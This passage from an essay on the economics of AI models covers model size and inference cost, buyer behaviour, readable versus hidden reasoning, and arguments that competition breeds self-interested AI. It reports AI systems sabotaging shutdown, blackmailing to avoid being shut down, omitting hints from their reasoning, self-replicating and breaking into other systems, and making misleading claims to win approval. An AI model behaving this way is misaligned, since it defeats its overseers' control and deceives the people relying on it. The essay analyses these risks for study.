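For Chinchilla, the size term in the loss is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752. Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the size term to 0.1037. To keep the loss the same, the data term has to fall to 0.0530, which takes 2.6 times as much data, or about 3.65 trillion tokens. The smaller model needs 30% more operations to train, an extra 1.78 × 10^23, but uses 70 billion fewer operations for every token served. After serving about 2.5 trillion tokens, it has used fewer operations in total than the larger model.

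| Parameters | Training tokens for equal loss | Training operations | Operations per served token | Beats the next larger model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 140 billion | – |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 7.7 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 2.5 trillion served tokens |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 × 10^24 | 35 billion | 66 trillion served tokens |

Halving the model again is much harder, because the data has to make up for a larger loss of quality. By this formula, no model with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters could match Chinchilla, however long it trained.

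These figures are only illustrative. Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover the data from a published chart, and the standard error of the 2085.43 estimate is 1293. With DeepMind's original estimates, the half-sized model would need only 1.8 times the data and would be cheaper to train as well as to run. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that small ones keep improving up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter, but more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs predict. The 35-billion model has about 104 tokens per parameter, at the edge of the range DeepMind tested. The 17.5-billion model has nearly 1,700, so it probably needs more data than the table shows.

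Still, popular models pass the first break-even point easily. Microsoft's Azure AI service processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, or 2.5 trillion every two or three days, though it spread them over many models. Developers have responded as the formula suggests. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, and *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) cites models trained on 44 to 93 times the data Chinchilla's formula recommends. It also found that a smaller model can be slower than a larger one if it has the wrong shape, for example too many layers that must run one after another.

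### Many attempts with a small model

The case for small models gets stronger if customers can try a problem several times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of operations available for answering and lets smaller models make more attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the operations a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

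That overstates the gain from repeated attempts when problems differ in difficulty. A model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the others also has an average success rate of 20%, but giving it ten attempts doesn't raise that rate. Roberts and colleagues allow for this and still find that the best model is much smaller, and trained for much longer, than Chinchilla's formula recommends. They tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters and extrapolated from those. They also count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so the result applies best where something can pick out the right answer, as automatic tests often can for code.

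Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that the leading models shrank by nearly a factor of ten after GPT-4, and gives the surge in demand for AI products as one reason. But Epoch inferred the sizes of closed models partly from their prices and speeds, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, so the estimates are weak evidence that cost was the cause. The market research firm Omdia found that the parameter counts of leading models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the two years before, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026).

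Large models may still survive, because some customers may pay for quality that no small model can reach on the most demanding work. Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their closed models, so outsiders can't easily check how far the trend has continued in 2026.

### Sparse models, distillation and routing

Developers can also make a model cheap to run without making it small. A sparse model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. By the 2*N* rule, each token takes 74 billion operations instead of 1.34 trillion, about 18 times fewer. The computer still has to keep all 671 billion parameters in memory, so sparse designs best suit large providers, which can spread the cost of that memory over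 many customers.

Distillation changes the trade-off again, because it trains a small model on a larger model's answers, while the formula assumes training on ordinary text. A large model can then be worth building even if it is too expensive for most customers, because it improves the cheaper models they buy.

Routing sends each question to the cheapest model that can handle it. Suppose a small model costs *c* per question, a large model costs *C*, and a check that spots bad answers costs *k*. If the small model answers a share *s* of questions well enough, trying it first costs *c* + *k* + (1 − *s*)*C* on average. This is less than *C* when

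*s* > (*c* + *k*) ÷ *C*

If the small model costs one cent, the large one costs ten cents and the check is free, trying the small model first saves money when it answers more than 10% of questions well. If the check costs five cents, the small model has to answer more than 60% well. A firm that can run automatic tests on its code can therefore save far more from routing than one that needs a lawyer to read every answer.

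Many models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer, and customers pay for it by the token. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens for text from Claude Fable 5.2, so an extra 20,000 tokens of reasoning cost 80 cents. If they raise the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 92%, the extra reasoning is worth buying only when a correct answer is worth more than $40. A repair to a payment system could easily be worth that much, but not the answer to a quiz question. Competition should therefore favour models that can adjust how long they think, or let the customer choose.

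Part of the price of reasoning models has been profit margin. In Du's data, the typical reasoning model cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024, about 19 times as much as an ordinary model. DeepSeek then released its R1 reasoning model at $0.55. Du argues that nobody could have charged so little if reasoning were inherently that expensive. DeepSeek could have been selling at a loss, but its price at least shows that a rival could charge far less than the early leaders.

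### What buyers reward

All of these forecasts assume that buyers care about cost. The best evidence comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that uses data from Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. A 2026 journal article with the same main title (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis) reports the same general pattern.

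By the end of 2025, a model as capable as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth of what it had two years earlier. Most customers put the savings into better models instead of spending less per token. Over 2025, the average price they paid held steady at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, while the median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a scale where the best model scored just over 0.7.

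Prices may also be falling unevenly. Du found that they halved about every 1.1 years among cheap models but followed no clear trend among the most expensive. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Du groups models by price. When a leading model becomes cheap, it leaves the expensive group, and the prices that remain there stay high.

Open-weight models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same test scores, yet most customers chose closed ones. The working paper gives two accounts of the open models' share of tokens, both below half. In its introduction, the share is consistently below 30%, but in its detailed results, the share rises from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and falls back to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue (2025), who also used OpenRouter data, found that closed models handled 80% of tokens on average at about six times the price.

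Buyers may have good reasons for this. The tests could miss differences in quality, and firms may value support, privacy or a familiar name. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that the marketplace's customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's new Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini cost less than half as much for input and scored 72.9% on a coding test against Claude's 60.4%. Google limited how much customers could use Gemini at first, which accounts for some of the gap in use. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may have had better "vibes" for coding, or worked better with the tools programmers already used.

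Demirer and colleagues also estimated the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use changes when the price changes by 1%. When one provider of an open-weight model charged 1% less than the others, it served about 1.1% more tokens. This response is surprisingly weak for providers selling the same model, but they differed in speed and reliability, and some customers let OpenRouter choose a provider for them. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower still, because many of the extra customers came from other providers of the same model. A general price cut would therefore probably reduce total spending on tokens in the short run. Over several years, however, use has grown enormously as prices fell, because firms have had time to find new uses for cheap AI.

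Anthropic found even weaker price sensitivity among businesses that built Claude into their own software in August 2025. More expensive tasks were more common, because programming is both expensive and popular. After Anthropic adjusted for the type of task, a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use. But this compares different tasks that customers gave to Anthropic's models. A firm could keep using AI for its most expensive task and still switch to a cheaper rival, so the result provides little evidence about competition between designs.

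Customers move quickly to better models. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of tokens, and none of them had existed in February. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place in Epoch AI's index of capabilities has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. But many customers who switch stay with the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models barely changed.

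People also use different models for different jobs. Programmers on OpenRouter used models with an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translators, and paid far more per token. This fits the forecast that buyers pay for capability where it is valuable. Legal work fits the forecast less well, because its users paid only $0.16 per million input tokens, slightly less than translators, even though legal mistakes can be expensive. These users may have been sorting large numbers of documents rather than asking for advice.

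Routing was less common than its savings would suggest. In mid-2025, about half of the firms on Azure used a single model in a given month, and most of the rest sent more than 90% of their work to one model. Azure mainly offered OpenAI's models at the time, so these firms had fewer models to choose from than OpenRouter's customers. Datadog's figures for 2026 suggest that using several models has since become more common.

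Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and its customers are mostly young software companies. Larger firms might respond to prices differently. But the evidence so far suggests that selection pressure has been stronger on quality than on price, at least among models that are already cheap relative to the value of their work.

### What Amazon's Ergo saves

The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that Ergo finished coding tasks from Amazon's own businesses about 3.5 times as fast as Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. The Opus cost and time below follow from those ratios.

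| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 65.4% | $1.41 | 14.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.6% | $1.58 | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.3% | about $14 | about 50 |

For 100 tasks, Opus costs about $1,270 more than Ergo and fails about 20 fewer, which is about $64 for each failure it prevents. A firm whose programmers cost $60 an hour should choose Opus if a failed task wastes much more than an hour of their time, and Ergo if it wastes less. The Rundown AI similarly advises firms to count retries and human review before they compare prices.

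If automatic tests catch every failure, a firm can do better by using both Ergo and Opus. It can give each task to Ergo first and send the 34.6% that Ergo fails to Opus, at an average cost of about $6.30 per task. Together, the two models should complete at least as many tasks as Opus would alone, for less than half the price. The case for Ergo is weaker on very long tasks, where it passed 20.5% in Amazon's tests, compared with 60.1% for Opus and 72.6% for Fable 5.2.

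In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the programmer Adam Bien used Ergo and Opus to turn a podcast transcript into a web page. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, and Opus cost $1.04. Opus found 32 working links and Ergo found 20. Opus also asked before including a personal detail about the guest, which Ergo included without asking. Bien thought these differences made Opus worth three to five times as much as Ergo for the job. One run proves little about either model, but it shows how a buyer can reasonably ignore a large discount when both prices are small.

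### Why competition might make reasoning unreadable

People can check a model by reading its chain of thought. If an agent writes that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the code, a person or a second model can stop it. Safety researchers therefore want to know whether models will keep reasoning in text.

"Hidden reasoning" can mean that a developer withholds the reasoning text from customers but reads it internally. It can also mean that a developer builds a model that does most of its reasoning in internal calculations and never turns them into text, so not even the developer can read them.

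Competition already encourages developers to withhold their models' chains of thought, because rivals could use them to train their own models. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for not showing customers the raw chain of thought. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning, and thought this would work only if it didn't train the model to write reasoning that pleased users. Withholding the chain of thought may therefore help keep it an accurate record of the model's reasoning, though outsiders then have to trust the developer to read it.

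The argument that competition will replace text altogether starts with the cost of text. In Bien's test, one step of Ergo's work used 4,749 output tokens, of which only about 300 appeared in the answer. If internal calculations could do the same reasoning for a fifth of the cost, that step's output would cost about three quarters less, and the customer would get the answer sooner.

Text may also limit how well a model can reason. At each step, a language model works with thousands of numbers but then outputs a single token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, which carries only about 17 bits of information. Later steps can reuse some of the earlier calculations, but the final result of one step reaches the start of the next only through the chosen token. A model that passed on the numbers themselves could carry several possible solutions forward without putting any of them into words.

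Hao and colleagues tested this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), using GPT-2, a small, old model. On a logic task that required searching many possible paths, the version that reasoned in numbers got 97% right, compared with 78% for ordinary chain of thought. On school mathematics it got only 34% right, compared with 43%, but used about a third as many tokens. The experiment shows that text can be a handicap on some problems. It is much less certain whether this carries over to models thousands of times larger.

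Reasoning could also become unreadable without any new design. Training that rewards correct answers and penalizes length gives a model no incentive to write complete sentences, so its reasoning could shrink into a private shorthand. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, a token charge also shortened the agents' reasoning, but it greatly reduced their accuracy.

### When readable reasoning pays for itself

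The review rule can show which of these pressures matters more. Suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of tasks, each uncaught error costs the firm $500, and a reviewer catches 60% of errors with readable reasoning but only 50% without it. Readable reasoning then lowers the average cost of uncaught errors from $12.50 to $10 per task, saving the firm $2.50. At Fable 5.2's price, $2.50 would buy 62,500 tokens of reasoning, so a firm that bears the cost of its errors would often be willing to pay for readable reasoning.

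If reasoning without text also cuts the model's error rate from 5% to 3%, uncaught errors cost $7.50 per task instead of $10, even though the reviewer still catches only half the errors. The firm would then choose the unreadable model even if both models cost the same. Buyers have so far cared more about quality than price, so a gain in performance threatens readable reasoning more than the cost of tokens does.

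This calculation counts only ordinary mistakes. Readable reasoning could matter much more for rare and serious failures, such as an agent deliberately hiding what it is doing. Much of the harm from such failures might fall on people other than the buyer, in which case the buyer would have little reason to pay for a readable model. Readable reasoning would then carry a safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of a safer design.

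### Why text might last

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep reasoning in text. Language models learn from text that people have already written, and a computer can process all the tokens of a document at once during training. If each step of reasoning depends on internal numbers from the step before, the computer has to work through the steps in order, which makes training slower and more expensive. Text also makes it easy to teach reasoning by example. A person can write out a good solution, and a developer can distil a large model's reasoning into a small one, even if their designs are quite different. A model usually can't use another model's internal numbers.

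Developers also use a model's written reasoning to find out why it failed. Suppose a coding agent keeps breaking a customer's website. If its reasoning shows that it misread the instructions, an engineer knows what to fix. Without that text, the engineer may have to try one change after another. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the reasoning readable even if no customer asks for it.

Customers are a less reliable source of pressure for readability. A bank that has to justify its loan decisions may insist on an explanation, but a model can write one afterwards that has little to do with how it reached the decision. Even the chain of thought can mislead. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only about a quarter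 of the time. If buyers learn that such text is unreliable, they will pay less for it.

In late 2026, models on sale still normally reason in text, and customers pay for that text by the token, though many can't read it. Amazon's service charged Bien for Ergo's reasoning tokens without returning them, but Ergo's price was low enough that he didn't think the extra tokens mattered. Because Ergo's weights are public, a firm that runs the model on its own computers should be able to see the full text. For closed models, only the developer can be sure how much of the reasoning is readable. Outsiders couldn't work this out from a falling token count, because the model might be reasoning internally or might have learned to write more concisely.

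## Whether competition breeds self-interested AI

Customers who can't read a model's reasoning have to judge from its results whether it is pursuing their goals or others. There are two well-known arguments that advanced AI will look after itself. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that an advanced system would protect itself and gather resources because both help with almost any goal. His argument would apply even to an AI with no rivals. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued that in a large population of AIs, those that promote their own spread will crowd out the rest. That process requires competition, but it doesn't require any AI to plan ahead.

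### From avoiding waste to seeking resources

Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that an AI able to rewrite itself would become the rational agent of economics textbooks. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns every possible future a number for how desirable it is, and probabilities that express its beliefs. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each future.

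Omohundro's argument starts from the resources that inconsistent preferences waste. A system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive from one to the next and end up where it started, having wasted petrol. Other inconsistencies would let a bookmaker sell a system a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Omohundro calls these weaknesses vulnerabilities, and relies on a theorem that a system with none of them must act as if it maximised expected utility. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove its vulnerabilities, because they use up resources that could serve its goals.

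Since more resources help with most goals, Omohundro (2008) expects AI systems to have four "drives": to use resources efficiently, to avoid shutdown, to acquire more resources, and to find new ways of reaching their goals. *The Basic AI Drives* describes these as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In Omohundro's example, a chess program whose utility is the number of games it will win would resist shutdown, because it can't win games when it is off. It would protect its utility function, because a version with different goals would win fewer games. It might also try to build a spaceship, because most matter and energy is in space.

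Competition between firms would not by itself make an AI consistent in every choice. Omohundro describes a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution had never corrected the mistake because the bird's ancestors had never met a bumper. He expects a self-improving AI to look ahead and fix weaknesses before they cause harm, but a market works more like evolution, which corrects only the mistakes that come up. Customers will abandon an AI travel agent that keeps cancelling and rebooking the same hotel, but they have no reason to pay for consistency in choices it never faces.

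### Whether avoiding waste requires a utility function

The theorem assumes that the system can compare every pair of outcomes. In a talk in November 2007, Omohundro defended this assumption by arguing that the system might have to choose between any two outcomes. But it can choose one without preferring it. A person may toss a coin to decide between two careers without thinking them exactly equal. An extra $100 a year for one career often doesn't settle the choice, though it would if the person thought the two were exactly equal.

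A system with such gaps in its preferences can avoid being exploited if it never takes an option that is worse than one it has already turned down, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023. Suppose a system has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, even if the Paris job comes with a $100 bonus. Without Thornley's rule, it could swap Paris with the bonus for Rome, then swap Rome for Paris without the bonus, and lose $100. With the rule, it refuses the second swap. No utility function describes this system's preferences, because Rome would have to be worth exactly as much as Paris both with and without the bonus. The system has to remember its earlier options, but that is a small burden. Pressure to avoid waste therefore doesn't force a system to rank its own shutdown against every other outcome.

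Even a system that maximises a utility function may have little use for extra resources. As Rohin Shah argued in 2018, any behaviour maximises some utility function. A driver who circles the Bay Area, for example, wastes no petrol if driving is the goal. A translation system whose only goal is to finish the current page gains almost nothing from extra resources or from running tomorrow. The drives to acquire resources and keep running require goals that extend far into the future and that more resources would serve. Customers might create such goals unintentionally, since an agent that runs a business for a year gains more from staying on than one that translates a page.

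Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that real decisions involve too many interacting variables for any computer to work out a complete utility function, and concludes that AIs won't converge on these drives. This is less persuasive, because an agent needs only a rough estimate to work out that it can't finish a job once it is switched off. Similarly, a company's managers can't calculate the exact profit from every possible action, but they know that the company can't earn anything after it closes.

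Experiments on language models give mixed support to Omohundro's picture. Hadfield and Koh cite several in which models chose much as expected-utility maximisers would, and another that cast doubt on whether models have stable preferences. In 2025, almost all the models in one set of tests did barely better than guessing on problems about maximising profit. Yet in safety tests that year, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Claude tended to blackmail people who seemed about to shut it down. If models that are bad at economic reasoning already act as if to preserve themselves, the behaviour probably comes from something else, such as the human writing they learned from.

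### Selection in a population of AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI easily meets these conditions, which don't require AIs to reproduce by themselves. He expects companies to adapt agents to different jobs, developers to base new models on old ones or at least reuse their data and designs, and some agents to attract more users than others.

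By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that increases an AI's own spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless will often count. This definition is broad enough to include much ordinary commercial success, so the conclusion that competition breeds selfish AI is less alarming than it sounds. The more worrying forecast is that AIs will deceive people, seek power and follow weak rules. If one company tells its agent not to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, Hendrycks expects the second agent to do better, because it can do everything the first can and also profit from undetected crimes.

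Hendrycks supports the argument with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) ÷ *w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is how many copies it leaves, *w̄* is the average number of copies, and Δ*z* is how much the copies differ from the original. The covariance term is positive only if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term covers changes during copying.

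Suppose half of all agents cut corners. If each of them leaves 1.2 copies and each honest agent leaves one, the share that cut corners rises from 50% to 54.5%. If buyers spot and reject a third of the corner-cutting copies, each corner-cutting agent leaves 0.8 copies and the share falls to 44.4% instead. If buyers reject nothing but developers retrain a quarter of the corner-cutting copies to be honest, the share falls to 40.9%. Lewontin's conditions therefore allow selection to work on AI but don't determine which traits it will favour. Hendrycks's forecast also depends on deception and power-seeking remaining advantageous after buyers and developers respond to them.

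### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) compare AI development to the domestication of dogs. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but they are mostly friendly because people decided which ones would breed. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners take more control of it. People may well select AIs for obedience, so even a fiercely competitive market needn't favour selfish ones. Caplan similarly expects employers to copy docile ems (emulated brains). But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be very dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision.

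In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They expect deception and parasitism in ecosystem scenarios, since even very simple digital organisms have developed both under such conditions.

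They also think breeding AI is less safe than breeding animals. Farmers selected for traits that didn't affect their control over the herd, while developers select for intelligence, which could help an AI deceive people and escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also reports their warning that any imperfect control over reproduction will favour the variants best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

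Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them any harder to control. This is a weak example, because a chess program can only move pieces, while an agent may have access to files, money and the internet. Boudry has a better answer to the point that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, which is that medieval farmers bred crops and animals without any central programme, and their varied tastes produced many different breeds. Many independent users are therefore less likely to converge on a single selfish type. This holds only as long as their tastes vary. If nearly all of them reward the same harmful trait without noticing the harm, it will spread just as it would under a single breeder.

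The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions produce offspring.

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in the journal in July 2026 with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that breeders will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000, for example, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability,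 but think it could make an ecosystem possible. Since the worst outcome is the collapse of society, they want regulation before the evidence is conclusive.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that precaution also harms people, such as those who went without a COVID vaccine when governments suspended it over a rare side effect. He adds that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance, without knowing anything about genetics. But a developer may run millions of copies of a model with the same fault, whereas a breeder's mistake affects one litter. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI, so the two sides disagree more about how close the danger is than about what to prohibit.

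### Machines that make too many machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study an economy in which firms care only about profit and nobody wants selfish machines. The machines make consumer goods and more machines. Each new machine runs a copy of the software of the machine that made it, and this software determines how many copies a machine makes before it starts making consumer goods. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, but they can't change the software.

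Copying can crowd out consumption. Suppose *H* million machines share a fixed supply of electricity and produce 4*H* ÷ (*H* + 1) million units of output each period, and each machine must be replaced every period using one unit of output. One million machines produce two million units. Half of these replace the machines and the other half go to people, who would get less with any other number of machines. Three million machines produce three million units, all of which are needed to replace the machines, so people get nothing.

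If buyers can read the software, they can offer a low price for machines that copy themselves too much. Firms then have little reason to give those machines electricity, and they can die out. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the ones that copy themselves too much get as much electricity as the rest and multiply faster. In the only stable equilibrium, there are so many machines that each gets just enough electricity to replace itself, and human consumption is zero.

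Ely and Szentes find that buyers with good but imperfect information end up in the same place. Buyers see the number of copies a machine made, plus a random error. They reject the copies only if the reading is higher than any sound machine could produce. A sound machine makes one copy, so a faulty line that makes *h* copies per machine spreads if

*h* × (chance that the reading looks normal) > 1

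Suppose the error is never more than 0.1 either way, and larger errors are steadily less likely. A machine that makes 1.05 copies is detected 12.5% of the time. If buyers destroy the copies whenever they detect the excess, its line shrinks by about 8% per generation. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected only 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by about 0.5% per generation. Halving the excess halves the advantage but cuts the chance of detection by three quarters, so a line with a small enough excess always grows.

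This result depends on how buyers use the readings. In the model, they treat a machine as sound whenever a sound machine could have produced its reading, however unlikely that reading would be. Real buyers could distrust an unlikely reading, or compare hundreds of readings from the same line.

It also depends on very large errors being rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely, a machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected 5% of the time, and its lineage can shrink by about 4% per generation. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming the probability of an error changes smoothly, with no sudden drop at the limits.

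An unstable equilibrium can also collapse slowly. A line that grows by 0.5% per generation takes about 930 generations to go from 1% of the machines to half, and people might repair the software in that time. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests adding production costs that rise as machines multiply, and contracts that give people options besides destroying a faulty machine. The model is therefore stronger evidence that market prices alone may fail to stop such machines than that human consumption will fall to zero.

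### Control over copying in 2026

Hendrycks's forecast becomes more likely if people lose control over copying, or if buyers and developers can't detect traits that help an AI spread but harm their interests. As of late 2026, people still decide which models to train, sell and withdraw, which is much closer to breeding than to an ecosystem. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but somebody normally has to start the copy and pay for the computer it runs on.

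*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), however, reports that in experiments a language model can reproduce with inherited variation if its environment runs and trains it, much as a host cell supplies a virus with the machinery to reproduce. Some lineages began to copy themselves perfectly and so stopped evolving. An AI that escaped and made only exact copies of itself could do a lot of damage, but its descendants would not become more selfish.

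AI agents have also escaped human control without any history of natural selection. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. One reader of Boudry's essay called the attack functional self-preservation. METR's finding fits Omohundro's argument better than Hendrycks's, because the agents seem to have sought access as a means to a goal people had given them. It also counts against Boudry's claim that a system without evolved drives will wait for instructions.

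### Whether buyers can detect the trait

Boudry points out that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models, which makes deception a disadvantage. But companies can only do this when they notice the deception, and an AI that appears useful may sell as well as one that is. Chen and colleagues found that Claude's written reasoning often left out hints it had used, and He and colleagues found that people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI produced more of them. Both results suggest that a trait could go unnoticed if it rarely causes an obvious failure, though neither concerns AIs that promote their own spread. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, agents that gave cheap, wrong answers took over because nobody checked the answers.

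Better records could help with detection and control. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that developers of high-impact agents record where each version's prompts, memories, tools and model changes came from, and sign each version so that they can revoke it. It also proposes prohibiting agents from deploying themselves without supervision or acquiring cloud computing on their own. With such records, buyers could compare many agents from the same line, which would expose much smaller faults than testing one agent could. Developers could then withdraw every copy that inherited a fault, as long as the copies were still running on computers people controlled.

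## Conduct that customers and rivals reward

An AI system may mislead people simply because misleading answers sell, even if it has no goals of its own. Markets reward what buyers notice and pay for, so competition should lead AI systems to behave well where buyers can easily check quality and badly where they can't.

A programmer can run tests on new code, so an agent that falsely claims to have fixed a bug won't fool anyone for long. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension may not learn for 30 years whether the advice was good.

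### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 what can happen when buyers can't check quality. His example was used cars, some of which are bad ("lemons"). Sellers know which cars are lemons but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and pushes the price down further.

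The same could happen to AI agents that write research reports. Suppose a careful agent costs $8 per report to run, and a careless one that invents some of its sources costs $2. Buyers would pay $10 for a careful report and $4 for a careless one, but can't tell them apart. If half of all reports are careful, buyers will pay only the average value of $7, so sellers of careful reports lose money and leave the market. The price then falls to $4, even though buyers would have paid more for careful reports than they cost to produce.

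Careful agents can cover their costs if they write at least two thirds of the reports, because the average report is then worth $8 or more. But careless agents still earn $6 more per report, so developers have a reason to build careless agents until the careful share falls below two thirds.

Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can keep good products on sale. Suppose a developer promises $20 to any buyer who finds an invented source in a report, and buyers find one in half of careless reports. The promise costs a careless developer $10 per report, which eliminates its profit, and costs a careful developer almost nothing. The guarantee works only if buyers eventually discover enough of the faults.

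### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models to win an audience's approval. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about the news. Each message was based on a real product description, biography or news article, and they instructed the models to stay truthful.

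Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and chose one. In one training method, the models learned to imitate the winning messages. In another, called text feedback, they also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages. GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content. The results for text feedback were:

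| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims | Messages with other harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% | – |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% | – |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% | Populist rhetoric: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% | Populist rhetoric: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.6% to 1.9% |
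| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods. In a pitch for a watch case, the trained model wrote that the case was silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. The gains held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%).

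The increases look larger in relative terms. El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's 14% rise in misleading sales pitches amounts to about three more per thousand. Lying also can't fully explain the models' success. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 40% although it won hardly any more sales, while Llama's posts became more popular and more truthful.

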